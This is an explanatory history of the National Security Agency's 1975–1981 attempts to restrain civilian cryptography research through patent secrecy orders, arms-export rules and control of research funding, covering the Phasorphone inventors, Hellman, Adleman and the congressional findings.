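In a simple version, the pattern is a fast sequence of +1s and −1s. The transmitter multiplies the voice signal by the sequence, and the receiver multiplies the result by the same sequence. Since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1, the second multiplication restores the voice. A stream cipher works on the same principle, since adding the key stream a second time restores the message.

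The inventors claimed only a moderately high degree of security, and buyers could already get comparable scramblers, but the new device would be much cheaper. Reason's *Data Privacy*, the magazine account that gives the inventors' side in most detail, put the planned price at $200, against several thousand dollars for existing devices. Time reported a price of about $100.

Accounts differ on how many inventors there were. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, mentioned three engineers in Seattle, while Reason and Time both counted four people. Legally there were three, because patent No. 4,188,580 names Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, who applied for it on October 20, 1977. The fourth person was Carl Quale, who helped develop the device but is not on the patent. Raike was a mathematician at the Naval Postgraduate School in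 Monterey, California, not an engineer in Seattle. He therefore worked for the Defense Department, which also includes the NSA.

Time reported that NSA officials were impressed enough by the device to offer the group research contracts and, when it declined, consulting work. The group refused that too, and the secrecy order came afterwards. The agency may have made the offers because it wanted the technology, or because contracts would have let it restrict the inventors' work without a secrecy order.

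### Six months of secrecy

The order on the Phasorphone came in April 1978, on or about the same day as Davida's. Several companies had expressed interest in the product, but the inventors had to stop marketing it. Their patent attorneys found out that the NSA was behind the order and began a slow correspondence with the agency. Daniel Silver, the NSA's general counsel, told the group that he could not explain the reasons for the order because they were classified.

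The inventors then hired Peter Olwell, a Washington consultant who had edited a newsletter on civilian nuclear reactors and knew how federal agencies worked. Under the order, they had to ask the Patent Office for permission before telling him what they had invented. While they waited, the office told them that the Department of the Army was responsible for the order.

This confusion arose because the armed services had set up their joint patent board before the NSA existed, and the agency never became a member. An Army legal office handled secrecy orders for the NSA, according to testimony to the House Committee on Government Operations. Olwell later learned from government files that the Army's own reviewer had advised against keeping the Phasorphone secret.

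Senator Warren Magnuson wrote to the NSA on the inventors' behalf in June, without visible effect. They then told their story to Deborah Shapley of *Science*, whose article appeared on September 8. The Associated Press and other news organizations then covered the story. Nicolai said publicly that the order seemed to be part of a general plan by the NSA to limit Americans' privacy. He said the agency had bugged people's telephones for years and now opposed a device that made this a little harder.

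Magnuson wrote again in September, this time to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides appeals against secrecy orders. He asked for a hearing at which the inventors could answer the NSA, but they never got one. The agency announced that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived", and the Patent Office rescinded the order on October 11.

### The argument inside the NSA

A once top-secret internal history of the dispute, which the NSA released in 2021, shows that the agency was divided from the start. The agency judged the Nicolai application by new criteria that Inman had introduced, and its main branches disagreed about the result.

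Two of the branches opposed secrecy. Neither research and engineering nor communications security, which protects American messages, thought that the invention warranted it. Howard Rosenblum, who ran communications security, accepted that Nicolai had made sophisticated use of spread-spectrum methods, but the methods were well known. He wrote that so many unclassified systems already used them that "it is too late to try to close the door". He therefore saw no sense in an order based only on the use of spread spectrum.

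The operations branch, which intercepts and reads foreign communications, wanted the order and considered the invention potentially dangerous. It was presumably concerned that a foreign army unable to afford scramblers at several thousand dollars each might buy Phasorphones at $200, which would make it harder for the agency to listen in. Reason, which knew nothing of the internal argument, also guessed that the low price had prompted the order. The low price is the strongest argument for the order, and Rosenblum's point does not fully answer it, because a technique can be public knowledge for years before somebody sells it cheaply enough to matter.

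But a secrecy order was a poor way to prevent that. If the methods were as widely known as Rosenblum said, another company could build a cheap scrambler without seeing Nicolai's application, and a foreign company could do so without regard to American patent law.

Inman decided to "err on the side of national security" and requested the order. He told Congress in 1980 that he had faced a split decision, and that the act forces an official to make "a quick, snap decision". The timing gives this claim some support. An applicant may file abroad without a license once six months have passed, and the Phasorphone order came almost exactly six months after the application.

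Defense Department figures make the excuse look weaker. From October 1977 through March 1978, the armed services' patent board received 2,831 applications, and only 98 of them, about 3.5 percent, were three months old or more when they reached its reviewers. If Nicolai's application was typical, reviewers had it for at least three months before the order went out. The question may well have reached Inman late, but in that case the government caused the delay.

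### Why the Nicolai order ended

Inman overruled the main technical argument against the order in April. Nobody has pointed to any discovery or publication between then and October that made the Phasorphone less dangerous. The most obvious change was the publicity. Nothing happened for three months after Magnuson's letter in June, whereas the order ended 33 days after the article in *Science*.

In a summary of the case that the Defense Department gave to Congress in 1980, an Army lawyer wrote that the government rescinded the order "during a major media attack on the secrecy system". He had no reason to flatter the inventors, since he was explaining why the Army had rejected their claim for damages. He was careless with details, though, and described the voice scrambler as a project to encrypt computers.

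Press coverage is therefore the most likely cause, but two other things probably helped. Magnuson's second letter arrived in the same weeks as the news reports, so nobody can separate their effects. And two branches of the NSA already believed that the order was unnecessary, which probably made it easier for the agency to abandon it under pressure.

Davida's work had already circulated, so the NSA could treat his secrecy order as futile, and a public university backed him from the start. Nicolai's group had no institution to speak for it, and its order lasted about three times as long as Davida's.

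Neither case is typical of what happened to other inventors. Reason magazine estimated from Patent Office figures that about 44 of the 292 orders in 1978 covered privately funded inventions. Hardly any of the inventors who received these orders appeared in the newspapers. The NSA had also restrained private cryptography before without attracting attention. The claims that the Defense Department listed for Congress include one from Howard Aiken, whose cryptography invention was put under a secrecy order at the NSA's request. The government denied his claim in 1971.

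### Inman's defense and Davida's answer

Inman testified in 1980 that the two cases showed "not a faulty law but inadequate Government attention to its application". His argument holds for the Davida case, in which a middle-ranking employee had requested an order on material already in circulation. Closer attention would have prevented the order.

Several branches of the NSA studied the Nicolai application and the director himself decided to impose secrecy, yet the agency withdrew the order within six months. More senior review would not have helped, because the director had already weighed the objections and chosen secrecy when in doubt. An official in that position has good reason to choose secrecy, since he may be blamed for releasing something harmful, while an unnecessary order mostly harms the inventor.

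Inman also suggested that Davida had brought the order on himself by seeking a patent. If he had published in an academic journal, Inman said, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The House committee's staff asked Davida about the implied criticism that he had placed profit above academic freedom. He replied that the university would receive the largest share of any profit from the patent. In the Wisconsin system that money could pay for research, so the university would depend less on state and federal funds. He argued that patents could therefore increase academic freedom.

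Davida's answer is reasonable but incomplete. More awkwardly, Inman's remark implies that the NSA could stop only inventors who applied for a patent. If the cipher was dangerous, a journal article would have spread it sooner and more widely than a patent application, which the Patent Office kept confidential until it granted the patent. Inman recognized this gap and soon began to look for ways to cover academic papers as well, which Davida opposed.

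Inman was more sarcastic about the Phasorphone. He told the committee that on the day he first heard from the inventors' lawyer, he also heard from their public relations representative, who wanted as much publicity as possible. He said the NSA had given the product a fine sales pitch, since customers ought to buy it if the agency wanted to restrict it. The secrecy order itself included a warning not to read it as "any indication of the value of such invention". Reason's chronology is less cynical than Inman's, and has the inventors trying their attorneys, a consultant and a senator before they went to the press. Both versions could be true, since a group about to launch a product may have had a publicist from the start.

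### What the order cost Nicolai's group

The inventors had spent $33,000 on developing the Phasorphone, and Reason reported that they had spent another $30,000 on lawyers. Under the patent treaties, they had a year from their American application to file abroad and keep its filing date. The order ended on October 11, 1978, nine days before that year ran out. By then they could afford to file only in Canada. Miller complained that the government's employees had worked on the case eight hours a day at the taxpayers' expense, while the inventors had to earn a living and pay for both sides.

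The inventors claimed $2.5 million in compensation. The Army denied the claim, saying that their patent had never been withheld. The Patent Office had lifted the order before its examiners decided whether the invention deserved a patent, so in the Army's view the inventors had no standing to claim compensation. The same claim was still pending at the NSA in 1980. If the Army was right, the government can silence an inventor for six months without owing him any money, provided it lifts the order before the examiners decide. The Patent Office issued the patent in February 1980.

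By then the group's experience with the patent system had led it to hide its work instead of relying on patents. In 1979 the group began to sell Cryptext, a $299 encryption device the size of a cigarette pack that plugged into Radio Shack's TRS-80 home computer. The inventors offered three ounces of gold to anyone who could break its code. They never applied for a patent on it, so the NSA had no application to restrict. To deter copying, they removed the identifying numbers from the components and sealed the components in epoxy.

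In January 1980 the State Department wrote to tell the group it needed a license to export cryptography. To get one, the group would have had to submit diagrams and a full explanation of how Cryptext worked. The State Department referred such applications to the NSA for advice, and the group decided not to sell abroad.

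## The 1977 warning that publishing cryptography was arms export

The export rules that discouraged Nicolai's group from selling abroad covered cipher machines and also information about ciphers. In July 1977, nine months before the secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai, Joseph Meyer warned academic cryptographers that their papers might be illegal under those rules. He wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Martin Hellman's papers on public-key cryptography and was to hold a conference in October where Hellman's group would present more work. Meyer wrote as a member of the institute, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

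Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quoted parts of the letter in *Stanford Magazine*. Meyer complained that IEEE groups had been "publishing and exporting technical articles on encryption and cryptology", a field that the ITAR covered. He claimed that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under the laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. He named no authors but listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. He ended by warning that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect".

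### From cipher machines to journal articles

Meyer's theory rested on the definitions in the ITAR, which the House Committee on Government Operations later set out in detail:

1. The munitions list, the State Department's catalog of weapons and military equipment, included "speech scramblers, privacy devices, cryptographic devices". The department applied this even to devices that used the unclassified Data Encryption Standard.
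2. The rules also controlled unclassified "technical data". This meant any information that someone could use or adapt to design, make or operate an item on the list. It also meant any technology of military importance that improved on the state of the art or created a new art.
3. Exporting technical data included mailing it abroad and disclosing it to foreigners inside the United States, for example at a symposium.
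4. An exporter needed a license from the State Department's Office of Munitions Control, which sent applications involving cryptography to the NSA for a technical evaluation. The office could refuse a license if it thought the export inadvisable for world peace, national security or foreign policy.

On this reading, an author needed a license before publishing a paper or giving a talk, because foreigners read the IEEE's journals and could attend its conferences. Public-key cryptography fitted the definition of technical data closely, because it had established a new art. The rules also left the author to determine, in consultation with the armed forces, whether his research advanced the state of the art.

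The weakest point in the theory was an exemption for published information. Nobody needed a license to export material that was on sale at newsstands, available free to anyone or held in public libraries. But a footnote required anyone who wanted to publish technical data to get the government's approval first. A contractor for the Commerce Department noticed that the ITAR no longer controlled information once somebody had published it, even though publishing it might have violated the ITAR.

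In August 1977, *Scientific American* described a public-key cipher, now called RSA, that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The three men offered a technical report on it to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for a copy. The footnote appeared to require them to get permission before making this offer, even though a report free to all looked like published information that anyone could mail abroad.

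### Stanford and the Cornell symposium

Hellman saw that he and his students might be in legal danger if they kept publishing, so he asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. In his memo, he conceded that secrecy had worked in the Second World War, when the Allies used new discoveries to strengthen their own ciphers and kept them from the enemy. But companies now needed ciphers, which they had not during the war, and Hellman argued that inadequate commercial cryptography posed "an internal national security threat". He also said that he had tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but that its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid. The agency could not warn scientists away from a subject without revealing that the subject mattered.

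Schwartz replied that publishing research on cryptography would not in itself break federal law. Neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prohibit it. The remaining concern was the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the statute behind the ITAR. Under a broad reading, a public talk about a cipher might count as an arms export, but it was unclear whether a prosecution on that basis would survive a First Amendment challenge. Schwartz noted "at least one contrary view" of the law, which was Meyer's. Hellman remembered Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

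The symposium was three days away. Hellman's graduate students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig would normally have presented their own research, but Schwartz advised against it. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might have trouble justifying paying their legal bills, and a long court case would hurt a new PhD more than a tenured professor. The students at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they agreed to let Hellman do it. On October 10, 1977, he presented their work at Cornell University while they stood beside him on the stage, and the symposium passed without incident.

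Meyer's letter did not stop the research from circulating, and the press coverage probably brought it a larger audience. But two students chose not to present their own work, even though no official had acted against them.

Hellman later regretted how he had made his decision. He recalled telling himself in the heat of the dispute to forget about what was right, because he would never have more of an impact on society. Inman's later account lends some support to Hellman's judgment about commercial cryptography. Inman, who had led the effort to restrain the researchers, told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users took up the new ciphers more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. He said that, with hindsight, he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make strong ciphers available to protect companies.

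### Whether Meyer acted alone

In April 1978 the Senate intelligence committee reported that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative as an IEEE member and no NSA official had prompted him. Its staff had interviewed people at the NSA, the IEEE and several other organizations and read more than 200 pages of documents. The full study was classified and the public summary was four pages long, so outsiders could not check how well the evidence supported the finding.

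The timing is consistent with Meyer having acted alone. He wrote on Inman's first day as director, so the letter is unlikely to have been part of a plan of Inman's, though somebody lower down could have encouraged him. Even if he acted alone, his opinions were probably not unusual inside the agency. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quoted, the agency regarded the technique that Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had published in 1976 as classified, although it accepted that they had worked without access to classified material.

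The Senate committee also criticized the export rules, finding that the vagueness of federal regulations on cryptology created uncertainty "not conducive to creative scholarly work". Meyer's letter is a good example, because the wording of the ITAR allowed a private individual to make a plausible threat of prosecution.

Inman declined to discuss the letter in his first press interview, in October 1978. In a speech the following January, he called the letter a personal initiative and rejected its main claim. He said that, as far as he knew, the law placed "no limitations whatsoever" on publishing private research on cryptography within the United States, or on exporting the publications. But he admitted that scholars could read the ITAR as restricting international exchanges and as requiring the government to review papers before publication in the United States. He said the NSA had taken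 the lead in trying to get the rules clarified.

### The Justice Department's opinion of May 1978

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, had meanwhile put the question to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The office replied on May 11, 1978, about three weeks after the secrecy order reached Davida. Its lawyers had found few court rulings to guide their opinion.

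In 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on "cryptographic ideas and information developed by scientists and mathematicians in the private sector". The department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) restated the reasoning. The ITAR's licensing rule could apply to companies selling arms abroad, but also to virtually anyone involved in a discussion through which technical data might reach a foreigner. The rule was a prior restraint because it required all of them to ask an official for permission before they spoke.

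The lawyers did not conclude that the government had to leave cryptography alone. They thought that a requirement to submit papers for review before publication "might meet First Amendment standards" if it satisfied two conditions:

- The standards for granting or refusing permission had to be precise enough to prevent arbitrary and inconsistent decisions.
- If officials wanted to block a paper, the government had to go promptly to court and justify the decision to a judge.

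The second condition the lawyers described would have required the government to go to court quickly to block publication. Under the ITAR as it stood, an author whom the State Department refused had to stay silent or find the money to sue.

The opinion may not have protected every professor. In a later memo, the Justice Department said the opinion had concerned information developed "independent of government supervision or support". Davida had a National Science Foundation grant, so on a strict reading the opinion might not have covered his work.

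Inman told the House committee in March 1980 that he had argued very strongly against the opinion. The general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department also disagreed with it. Inman was relaxed about the disagreement, remarking that people hire lawyers "to give you opinions that will support the positions you have taken". He did not consider the ITAR unconstitutionally vague, and he said that the opinion did not bind his agency.

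By then, though, Inman had publicly accepted much of what the Justice Department wanted. In his January 1979 speech, he said that any new restriction on publishing cryptography within the United States should have criteria as clear as secrecy allowed, and that the government should bear the burden of proof and have to obtain a court's approval. He disagreed with the department mainly over whether the existing export rules were lawful without such safeguards.

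Neither Press nor the Justice Department published the opinion, which Press treated as confidential advice given before a decision. It became public in February 1980, when a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations put it on the record at a hearing. For 21 months, cryptographers had no way of knowing that the government's own lawyers thought the licensing rule was unconstitutional. In September 1980, the academics discussing voluntary limits on publication with the NSA still had not received copies. The committee thought the academics were entitled to information that the other side had had for more than two years.

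### Why *Edler* did not settle the question

Inman took comfort from a court decision, *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). Edler, an American aerospace company, had agreed to give a French firm technical help with tape wrapping, a process connected with rocket and missile components. It applied for export licenses but began the work before getting an answer, and continued after the Office of Munitions Control refused. When the government prosecuted, Edler argued that the First Amendment protected the information it had sent. It lost at trial and appealed.

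The appeals court dealt with the constitutional problem by reading the ITAR narrowly. It held that the regulations covered only technical data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". For information with both peaceful and military uses, the exporter needed a license only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court ordered a new trial on that basis.

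An academic cryptographer could not safely rely on the peaceful purpose of his work, even if his ciphers had obvious civilian uses, because the munitions list covered cipher devices made for civilians. A foreign company that built one to protect bank transfers would still be making a listed article.

The Justice Department reviewed its opinion after *Edler* and reaffirmed it in August 1978. It said the ruling was helpful for blueprints and similar data used to produce military equipment, but did not resolve the constitutional questions about exporting cryptographic ideas. In 1981 the department explained the difference by comparing the case to a conspiracy. If one person agrees to help another rob a bank and supplies the necessary information, the First Amendment does not protect it, because it is part of the crime. Edler had likewise agreed to help a particular foreign firm, whereas Hellman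 had addressed an audience at Cornell and had no arrangement with anyone to build anything. The department did not accept that the government could require a license whenever a speaker had reason to know that somebody abroad might put his words to dangerous use.

The department's distinction is persuasive, but its lawyers did not always apply it. In the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, the government cited *Edler* as evidence that courts had upheld prior restraints on technical data.

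### The State Department's clarification of 1980

In February 1980, the Office of Munitions Control used Munitions Control Newsletter No. 80 to issue the clarification that the NSA had requested. The office said that the footnote "does not establish a prepublication review requirement" and that nobody needed its approval to publish technical data within the United States. This contradicted the part of Meyer's theory that concerned journals.

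The office reminded the public that academic presentations and even informal discussions still needed its prior approval if they disclosed technical data to foreigners. Researchers usually present new work at a conference before it appears in print, so the exemption for published information would often come too late to help them. Under the clarified rules, Hellman could have mailed his papers to a journal with foreign subscribers without a license, but he might still have needed one to read them aloud at Cornell if there were foreigners in the room. This restriction seems to have protected little, since a journal would reach many more foreigners than a lecture.

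The office also tried to define what counted as technical data in cryptography. Its definition excluded basic theoretical research, along with general mathematics, engineering and statistics that nobody could reasonably expect to be applied directly to cipher equipment. It included enciphering techniques, codebreaking methods, and "algorithms and other procedures purporting to have advanced cryptologic application".

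This helped little with RSA. The cipher applies number theory, the study of whole numbers, and its inventors used mathematics to explain why it worked. It is also a procedure for encrypting messages, so one paper could contain both exempt mathematics and a controlled algorithm, perhaps in the same paragraph. Davida told the House committee that theory and application often differ very little in computer science, because anyone with a microprocessor could quickly turn a theoretical procedure into a working machine.

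The office offered to tell researchers quickly whether a disclosure needed a license. But it sent the newsletter to about 1,200 registered manufacturers and exporters, who were not the people most worried about academic papers. The academics then in talks with the NSA received copies three months later. By September 1980, the office had issued no licenses that year for technical data on cryptography and knew of no significant comment on the newsletter. Researchers may have found that they did not need licenses, but they may equally have been unaware of the rules or ignored them. The committee judged that the clarification "seems to clarify little".

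### A conference on computer memory

Also in February 1980, the Commerce Department applied its own export rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), to an upcoming American Vacuum Society conference in Santa Barbara, California, on bubble memories, a new way of storing computer data. The department told the organizers to withdraw their invitations to Soviet, East European and Chinese scientists. The society's president cabled the withdrawals after learning that a violation could mean a $10,000 fine and a year in jail.

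The Chinese delegates had already set off. After the State Department intervened on their behalf, Commerce let them in with conditions. Speakers could discuss unpublished work only in general terms, without manufacturing details, and every foreign scientist had to sign a pledge not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc. A Commerce official told *Science* that, as he read the law, he would need an export license "just to engage in chit-chat about such data".

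The bubble memory episode shows that Meyer was not alone in thinking export controls could apply to conferences. Officials applied them to talks at an open meeting inside the United States, and a scientific society complied at short notice. The case did not involve cryptography, however, and the Commerce Department's rules were separate from the ITAR.

Less than a month earlier, the same department had advised Congress against monitoring scientific publications for sensitive data. It estimated that 1.5 million scientific and technical reports had appeared in the United States in 1978, and said that monitoring them would be extremely expensive and largely ineffective. It also warned that scientists might avoid whole areas of research if they thought officials were watching. The department doubted that publication did much harm, because readers usually need contact with the people who developed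 a technology to reproduce it. This argument is weaker for cryptography than for most engineering. If Davida was right about microprocessors, a competent programmer could build a cipher from the published description alone.

Some in Congress wanted to go further than the State Department had. A House bill introduced in May 1980 would have let the Secretary of Defense ban the publication of specified information about items on the munitions list, to prevent its unauthorized export. The House Committee on Government Operations called the bill the most drastic of that Congress's proposals on cryptology.

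The State Department proposed a revised ITAR in December 1980. It dropped the language about advancing the state of the art and exempted general mathematical information with no direct application to weapons. It also treated disclosing information to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but in most cases only if the speaker knew or had reason to know that the information would leave the country. The Justice Department considered the draft a significant improvement. But the draft did not require the government to justify a license refusal in court, and it could still apply to a speaker who had no connection to any foreign enterprise but had reason to believe that someone might take his data abroad.

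The Justice Department's lawyers found the licensing requirement presumptively unconstitutional when applied to a group that includes most academics who speak at international conferences. In the 1990s a federal judge, Patel, reached a similar conclusion about licenses for encryption software. In 1981 the lawyers could not predict whether a court would strike down the revised rules or interpret them narrowly, as in *Edler*, and they advised the State Department to narrow the rules itself.

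## The National Security Agency and research grants, 1975–1981

Export law could affect a scientist only when he was ready to speak or publish, but an agency that controls research money can act before the work begins. Without forbidding anything, it can reject a proposal, pass it to another agency that prefers secrecy, or fund the work on condition that officials check the results before publication. The scientist is still free to do the research at his own expense, so he has no ban to challenge in court. He may not learn that his proposal was rejected on security grounds, because unless the funder gives its reasons, the rejection looks the same as one for weak mathematics.

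The NSA did not have this kind of control in the 1970s. The Christian Science Monitor, in *A 'threat' to free research*, reported that the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for much of the unclassified cryptography research that concerned the NSA. The NSF encouraged its grantees to publish and sometimes required it. It had also overtaken the military as a funder of basic research, according to figures printed by the House Committee on Government Operations. In 1952 the Defense Department supplied $72 million of the government's $162 million for basic research, and the NSF supplied $1 million. The estimates for 1980 were $429 million from Defense and $814 million from the NSF. To influence academic cryptographers through funding, the NSA therefore had to either persuade the NSF to defer to it or start paying for research itself, and it tried both.

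### The rumor of 1975

In June 1975 a scientist told Fred Weingarten, an official in the National Science Foundation's computer research division, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. The scientist had an NSF grant and also worked with the NSA. Weingarten asked the NSF's lawyers whether he had been breaking federal law, and told them he would make no new grants in the field until they answered.

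They replied six days later that they had found no such statute and that the NSA's own legal office knew of none. They wrote that the NSA might have special authority over secret communications within the government, but that this had "nothing to do with support of research". The freeze on grants was too short to do much harm, but an unsupported remark from one grantee had been enough to stop new funding for a whole subject.

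### The meeting of April 20, 1977

Two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten on April 20, 1977. By his account, they suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over all cryptographic work and that the NSF was operating outside it. Weingarten answered that he had checked this nearly two years before and that no such directive covered research. They dropped the subject, apart from a later offhand remark that they would have to get a law passed. They also complained that the NSF was funding a new journal, *Cryptologia*, and cited a grant number, but the NSF had no involvement with the journal.

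The visitors wanted to "coordinate" with the NSF but did not define the word very well. Weingarten agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review but refused to accept secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". He told them that the NSF would turn down a proposal only for fully documented scientific reasons. An NSA reviewer could therefore point out a mathematical mistake, but could not block a project by hinting at dangers he was not allowed to explain.

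In a note for the files about the visit, Weingarten said he thought the NSA wanted to keep control of encryption expertise now that civilians also needed encryption. He wrote that a decision to give the agency such a large domestic role deserved serious debate at higher levels of government than "peanuts like me". He also concluded that the NSF should avoid informal agreements with the agency about particular projects or areas of research.

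On May 11 Corry wrote to Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, to thank him for his willingness to "cooperate with us in considering the security implications of grant applications". Pasta told his own superiors that he had not agreed to do this and did not feel qualified to do it. He had agreed only to use NSA staff as reviewers, so that they would know what research was under way and could give an expert opinion on its technical quality.

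Pasta did not set out the arrangement for Corry until November 28, more than six months later. The NSF would try to send the NSA copies of proposals that dealt explicitly with cryptology. It would treat any NSA comments as ordinary reviews and give applicants unsigned, word-for-word copies on request. The NSA's internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, supports Pasta's version. In it, Johnson (1998) wrote that Pasta believed academic freedom was at stake and refused to give the NSA any control over grants.

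In April 1978 the Senate intelligence committee concluded that the NSA had not pressed the NSF to withhold money from cryptologists. The committee said the NSF had accepted NSA reviewers because it knew of no other competent experts in the government. The conclusion is fair if pressure means getting the NSF to refuse grants, since the NSF kept funding the field. But two officials had told a grant manager that he was defying a presidential directive, and most people in his job would have taken that as pressure.

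### The NSF director's offer

The NSA had more success when it approached senior officials. The Office of Naval Research, which like the NSA belonged to the Defense Department, had paid for part of the work on the RSA cipher. According to Johnson, Inman visited the office's director to secure a commitment to coordinate all such grants with the NSA in future.

The NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, was also worried. After a briefing at the NSA in September 1978, he wrote to Inman about what to do if NSF-funded basic research began to touch on sensitive subjects. He suggested that the NSA spend $2 million to $3 million a year on unclassified research at universities. If it did, he wrote, NSF support "would undoubtedly be shifted" to other work. Inman found the idea "most attractive" and said it would let his agency manage the sponsorship of basic research. In December Atkinson wrote again to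 ask what progress Inman had made.

The House Committee on Government Operations later found nothing in this correspondence to suggest that the NSF was willing to abandon public cryptography. That is generous to Atkinson, who had offered to reduce the NSF's part in public cryptography, but he was following a normal practice. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* explains that the NSF had limited funds and usually let an agency with a practical interest in a proposal pay for it. A physicist whose project was taken over by the Department of Energy would probably notice little difference. But the NSA could classify research, so a mathematician who moved from NSF to NSA funding might lose the right to publish.

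Inman told an audience in January 1979 that accusations of undue NSA influence over NSF grants were "baseless." He said the NSA's reviewers had commented only on the technical merits of proposals. Pasta had described the same arrangement, which lasted about another 18 months.

### Leonard Adleman's proposal

Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of RSA, applied to the NSF in 1980 to renew his grant. He had already renegotiated his budget when Bruce Barnes of the NSF telephoned on August 14 to say the foundation would not fund parts of the proposal. When Adleman asked why, Barnes called it an "interagency matter". According to Landau, the NSF was willing to support his work on chip design and on how hard it is to solve problems in number theory, but not his work on cryptography or related problems.

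Inman called the next day and offered NSA money for the rest. Adleman told *Science* that he would not take it "in the present climate". He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". He had applied to the NSF and wanted no implicit commitment to the NSA. He thought that if the NSA wanted to classify his work and he refused, it might cut off his funds and leave him no due process.

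Ronald Rivest, Adleman's colleague on RSA, also had a proposal before the NSF, which he had mistakenly submitted a year early. Barnes warned him that he might hear from the NSA. Rivest was shocked that the agency wanted to fund Adleman's research, which he described as an attempt to understand what makes a computation easy or hard. He feared that officials were defining cryptography so broadly that they would interfere with basic computer science.

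RSA illustrates his point. To set up the cipher, a user picks two prime numbers, such as 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55. The user then subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results (4 × 10) to get 40. Next, the user picks two exponents whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40, such as 3 and 27 (3 × 27 = 81). The user publishes 55 and 3 but keeps 27 secret.

A stranger who wants to send the number 2 raises it to the power 3 and sends the result, 8. The user raises 8 to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 2. An eavesdropper who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can work out the secret exponent as easily as the user did. Splitting 55 is trivial, but no method known at the time could split the product of two 50-digit primes, although a computer could check within 15 seconds that a 50-digit number was prime.

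The cipher's security therefore depended on how hard it is to factor large numbers. That is an old question in number theory, the subject that the NSF was still willing to fund. A fast factoring method would have done more damage to RSA than most papers with "cryptography" in the title. If the NSF meant to separate harmless mathematics from sensitive work, this was a poor way to do it.

### The NSA's two explanations

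Inman explained the NSA's intervention to *Science* by saying that the agency had become interested in funding cryptography when academics entered the field, that it was now ready to begin, and that Adleman's and Rivest's proposals looked like good ones to start with.

He had given the NSF a different reason. He wrote to the foundation about the two proposals in July and August 1980. According to Wallerstein, whose account drew partly on a memorandum from the NSF director's office, the letters said the NSA had concluded that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. Both explanations could be true, since the agency would naturally want to sponsor research it considered dangerous. But the letters went well beyond comments on technical merit, and they made Adleman's fear of classification look reasonable.

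The NSF held back part of Adleman's grant before it had decided on a policy. Its acting director, Donald Langenberg, told *Science* that it was still trying to work one out. *Science* reported that this was apparently the first time the foundation had refused a researcher money for reasons unrelated to the merit of his proposal. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page on August 27.

### The terms of the grant

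President Carter's 1978 order on classification had taken away the NSF's power to classify information. An early version of the referral rule later included in the 2009 order required sensitive material from the foundation's employees or contractors to go to an agency that could classify it. On August 18, 1980, four days after the call to Adleman, the NSF's lawyers advised in a memorandum that the rule might apply to sensitive results from its grants. The House Committee on Government Operations thought that basic research under an NSF grant would almost never meet the test. By September, nobody had referred a case to the government's classification office under the rule.

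Langenberg announced a policy in November in letters to *Science* and *Nature*. The NSF would go on supporting cryptography, coordinate its funding with the NSA and encourage the agency to start its own program. It would also make sure that grantees reported anything that might need classification. On December 9 it approved Adleman's proposal, so he did not have to take NSA money. His award came with these terms:

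- The NSF expected officials to classify the results of its basic research only in "very rare instances".
- Adleman had to notify the NSF immediately of any material that might require classification.
- Before publishing potentially classifiable results, he had to give the NSF the option of reviewing them. He then had to wait for a decision, provided it came within 60 days.
- If officials classified the results, he had to help them secure all the related notes and papers.

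These terms were milder than a secrecy order, but Adleman had to judge which results were "potentially classifiable" without knowing which subjects worried the NSA. The terms would also have been harder for him to challenge than the export rules, because he had agreed to them.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to the same wording. It said the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research. It also thought the clause unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated mutually acceptable wording, and Rivest received his grant on September 25, 1981. In April 1982, President Reagan's new order on classification explicitly extended the duty to protect sensitive results to grantees. The duty applied when a grantee believed that the information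 required classification, so the scientist made the first judgment.

### The House committee's verdict

The House Committee on Government Operations adopted its report a week before the NSF approved Adleman's grant. The committee found "no law, policy or regulation" that gave the NSA dominion over research in public cryptography, and no evidence that private ideas in the field were "born classified". It feared that if the NSF began weighing the security implications of proposals, officials might come to treat all such research as classified from the outset.

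The committee did not investigate whether the NSA's exaggerated claims reflected official policy or the enthusiasm of individual employees. Johnson suggests the enthusiasm was widespread, writing that the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". He also records that Inman was upset by a draft of the report and complained to Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee. Boland then told Jack Brooks, the chairman of Government Operations, to coordinate such matters with the intelligence committee in future. The published findings still went firmly against the NSA.

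### What the pressure changed

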